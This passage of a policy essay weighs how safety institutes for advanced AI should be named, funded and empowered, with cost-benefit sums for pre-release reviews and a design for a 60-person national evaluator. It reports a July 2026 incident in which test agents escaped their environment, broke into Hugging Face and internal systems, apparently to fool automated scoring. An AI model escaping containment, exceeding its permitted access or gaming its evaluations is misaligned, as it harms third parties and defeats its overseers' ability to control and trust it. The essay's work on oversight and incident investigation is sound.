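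Another objection is that the word "safety" might lose an institute political support and access to companies. Brookings calls "safety institute" a misnomer because safety is only one part of what makes AI trustworthy, and because the phrase reminds people of extinction, a fear Brookings dismisses as speculative.

Dropping the word "safety" has not reliably protected institutes. The British institute gained money after it changed its name but still lost access to new models for a time. The American centre lost a director and then reportedly had to stop publishing. Australia put "Safety" in its institute's name and now plans to have it carry out compulsory assessments. Three examples are too few to be sure, but an institute's powers probably affect its relations with companies more than its name does. Araujo and colleagues think that institutes can work with companies more easily if they leave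 regulation to other agencies.

The Australian government's National AI Plan relied on existing laws and the regulators who enforce them. There is a good case for this, because the safety of an AI system depends on what people do with it. A medical regulator knows how tired doctors behave when a machine offers them an answer, which no laboratory test of a general model covers. But no health or banking regulator monitors a model that its developer is still testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Tony Blair Institute both want such regulators to have more resources, but as an addition to work on the most advanced models.

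The last objection is that delay does harm. Araujo and colleagues report that critics in the United States and Europe think safety work harms innovation, and that the Americans worry particularly about competition with China. The drug-review studies give these critics some support, because they suggest that slow reviews can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. An institute without powers can't order a delay, but a company may hold back a model while the institute tests it.

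### When a delay pays

A delay is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefit people lose by waiting. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the model has a serious hidden danger, times the chance that the review leads to a fix, times the damage the danger would otherwise do. The benefit lost is the extra value the new model would provide each day over the best one already available, added up over the delay.

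Suppose a new model would be worth £10 million a day more to its users than the best existing one. A 30-day review, the length proposed in the American AI Security Act, would cost them £300 million. If there is a 2% chance of a hidden danger that would do £50 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that the review leads to a fix, the review would prevent £500 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing.

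A shorter review might be better. If ten days gave a 40% chance of a fix, the review would cost £100 million and prevent £400 million of damage. The other 20 days would cost £200 million to prevent only another £100 million.

Nobody knows the chance of a hidden danger. If it were 0.5% instead of 2%, the 30-day review would prevent £125 million of damage, less than half its cost, and the ten-day review would only break even.

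A delay also achieves less if other models soon catch up. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months this year. If the danger is a skill such as hacking, an open-weight model may therefore have it about four months later.

If the £50 billion of damage built up evenly over a year, fixing the first model would prevent only a third of it. At the original 2% chance, the 30-day review would prevent about £167 million of damage, less than it costs, while the ten-day review would prevent about £133 million and still be worthwhile. These sums leave out the time a delay gives hospitals, banks and others to repair their own systems, which could be the delay's main benefit.

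Developers will care more about losing ground to their rivals. Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of models' capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. A developer that waited 30 days while its rivals carried on would lose about 60% of a typical lead, and a model that would have led for less than 30 days would never lead.

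Rivals would gain much of what that developer lost, so society would lose less. If every developer had to wait 30 days, all releases would move back together and each developer's lead would last about as long as before. Voluntary reviews put the most careful companies at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for making any review compulsory.

### Where AI differs from the older technologies

A reactor or an airliner stays in use for decades, so a regulator can spend years learning about one design. The top AI model on Epoch's index, by contrast, would typically change about six times during a standard ten-month FDA review. An AI institute therefore needs tests it can repeat quickly on each new model, and it will often have to publish results before it has settled what they mean.

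Most governments also have no frontier developer to inspect, whereas Japanese officials could enter Fukushima Daiichi and Norwegian officials could visit Snorre A. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Test results are harder to interpret for AI models that have many uses. The FDA judges a drug for particular patients with a particular disease, whereas a chatbot has no single purpose against which to weigh its risks. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX, but an open-weight release is irreversible because regulators cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

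Finally, people disagree about what the hazards of AI are. Nuclear engineers argued about how likely a meltdown was, but they agreed that one could happen. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a British campaign group, cites warnings of human extinction from Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies. In March 2025, Brookings dismissed fears of AI systems escaping control as fantasy. That looks too confident since the incidents of 2026, although an agent that can break out of a test is still far from being able to destroy humanity.

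A mandate can partly avoid the dispute over extinction risk by naming specific things to test, such as whether an AI agent gets round its controls. People on both sides can want to know the results of such tests.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows what happens when no public body is responsible for investigating. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking problems, without the safeguards in its public products. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

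Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible for the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

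OpenAI hired outside advisers and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. In its running public statement on the incident, it said their work would inform its own report (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

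The investigators concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the damage to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August, and they had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

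The outside inquiry was still useful. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas many news outlets had reported that they did it to steal the test answers. This affects the remedy, because securing the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

But under the terms, the investigators could not examine the questions a government would probably ask first, such as why OpenAI took a week to notice and whether its remedies will work. OpenAI answered these itself, and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. Companies that help with an American air accident inquiry don't decide what investigators may examine or publish.

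An article in Fortune (2026) claimed that the public knew about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But Hugging Face couldn't say whose agents were responsible. The government's new rules may not help much. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House testing framework includes no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models.

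Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an AI incident investigator modelled on the air accident board. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they had already called for better rules on sharing information about incidents. They say no government agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). The new body could demand documents and testimony and hire outside experts. To protect companies, it could open an inquiry only after a defined trigger and would have to limit the inquiry to that incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar agency, supported by compulsory incident reports.

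The main objection is that investigations would take too long. The R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* quotes the institute's policy director for cybersecurity, Tatyana Bolton, as saying that the timelines alone would make an NTSB-style body "almost impossible" for cyberattacks. She said this before the United States had its first national cyber director, and AI has since made the problem worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

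The limited inquiry came out 44 days after the period it examined, slightly less than the time a typical model stays in the lead. A full inquiry would often finish after a newer model had replaced the one involved, but it could still be worth doing because developers may reuse the training methods that caused the behaviour. An investigator would have to choose its cases, though, because METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at leading companies acted against their users' intentions, and a small office could investigate only a few in depth.

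### Five options for a country with 60 staff

A country with no frontier developer and enough money to employ 60 people could set up an evaluator without powers in a few months. The evaluator could use the British institute's free software, and 10 Downing Street says Prime Minister Andy Burnham is opening the institute's expertise to other countries. But developers would have little reason to give a small country early access to their models, so the evaluator would mostly test models that the public could already use.

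It would also be wasteful to repeat tests that the British had already done. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes specialise in what their countries know best, or that smaller countries share a regional institute. They point out that sharing could be awkward if one country's institute only does research and another's belongs to a regulator. Our country's institute could start with tests in our own language and on our public services, which foreign institutes are likely to neglect.

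A protected unit inside a body that promotes AI would be cheaper than a separate institute, because the two could share computers, lawyers and scarce engineers. The unit would need its own budget, a head whom the promoters couldn't dismiss, and the right to publish. Without these protections, it would resemble NASA's old safety offices. The head of the parent body might still overrule a unit that had them, as NASA's administrator did in 2006.

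A statutory evaluator would have a legal right to examine any advanced model on sale in the country and a duty to publish what it found, but no power to forbid anything. Sixty people could do this if they relied on allies for the most specialised tests. The weakness is that the market is small, so a developer might sell its model there late, or not at all, to avoid the trouble. The country should therefore copy the access rules of a larger neighbour where it can.

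A full regulator is probably out of reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the usual cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, while 60 specialists at £150,000 each would cost £9 million. ControlAI wants Britain to license the training of large models, the biggest data centres, and the applications built on licensed models. The first licence would have nothing to regulate in a country where nobody trains such models. ControlAI would also put its regulator under the British science department, which promotes AI, so the regulator would have the same weakness as Japan's NISA.

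A separate investigator could be very small, because it would have work only after an incident. It would need independence from the evaluator and the power to demand records from any company operating in the country. It could not compel a laboratory abroad to let it in, so in a case like the Medicare breach it would depend on the cooperation of the developer or a foreign government.

The best use of the 60 posts is probably a statutory evaluator with a safety mandate and a small, separate team of investigators. The evaluator might have 25 people to run and adapt tests, 15 to help the regulators of hospitals, banks and power stations apply the results, and ten for management, law and security. The ten investigators could join whatever body already investigates the country's air or rail accidents, which knows how to secure evidence and question witnesses. The regulators would use their existing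 powers to stop a hospital or bank from using a dangerous system, but nobody in the country could stop the developer from releasing it elsewhere.
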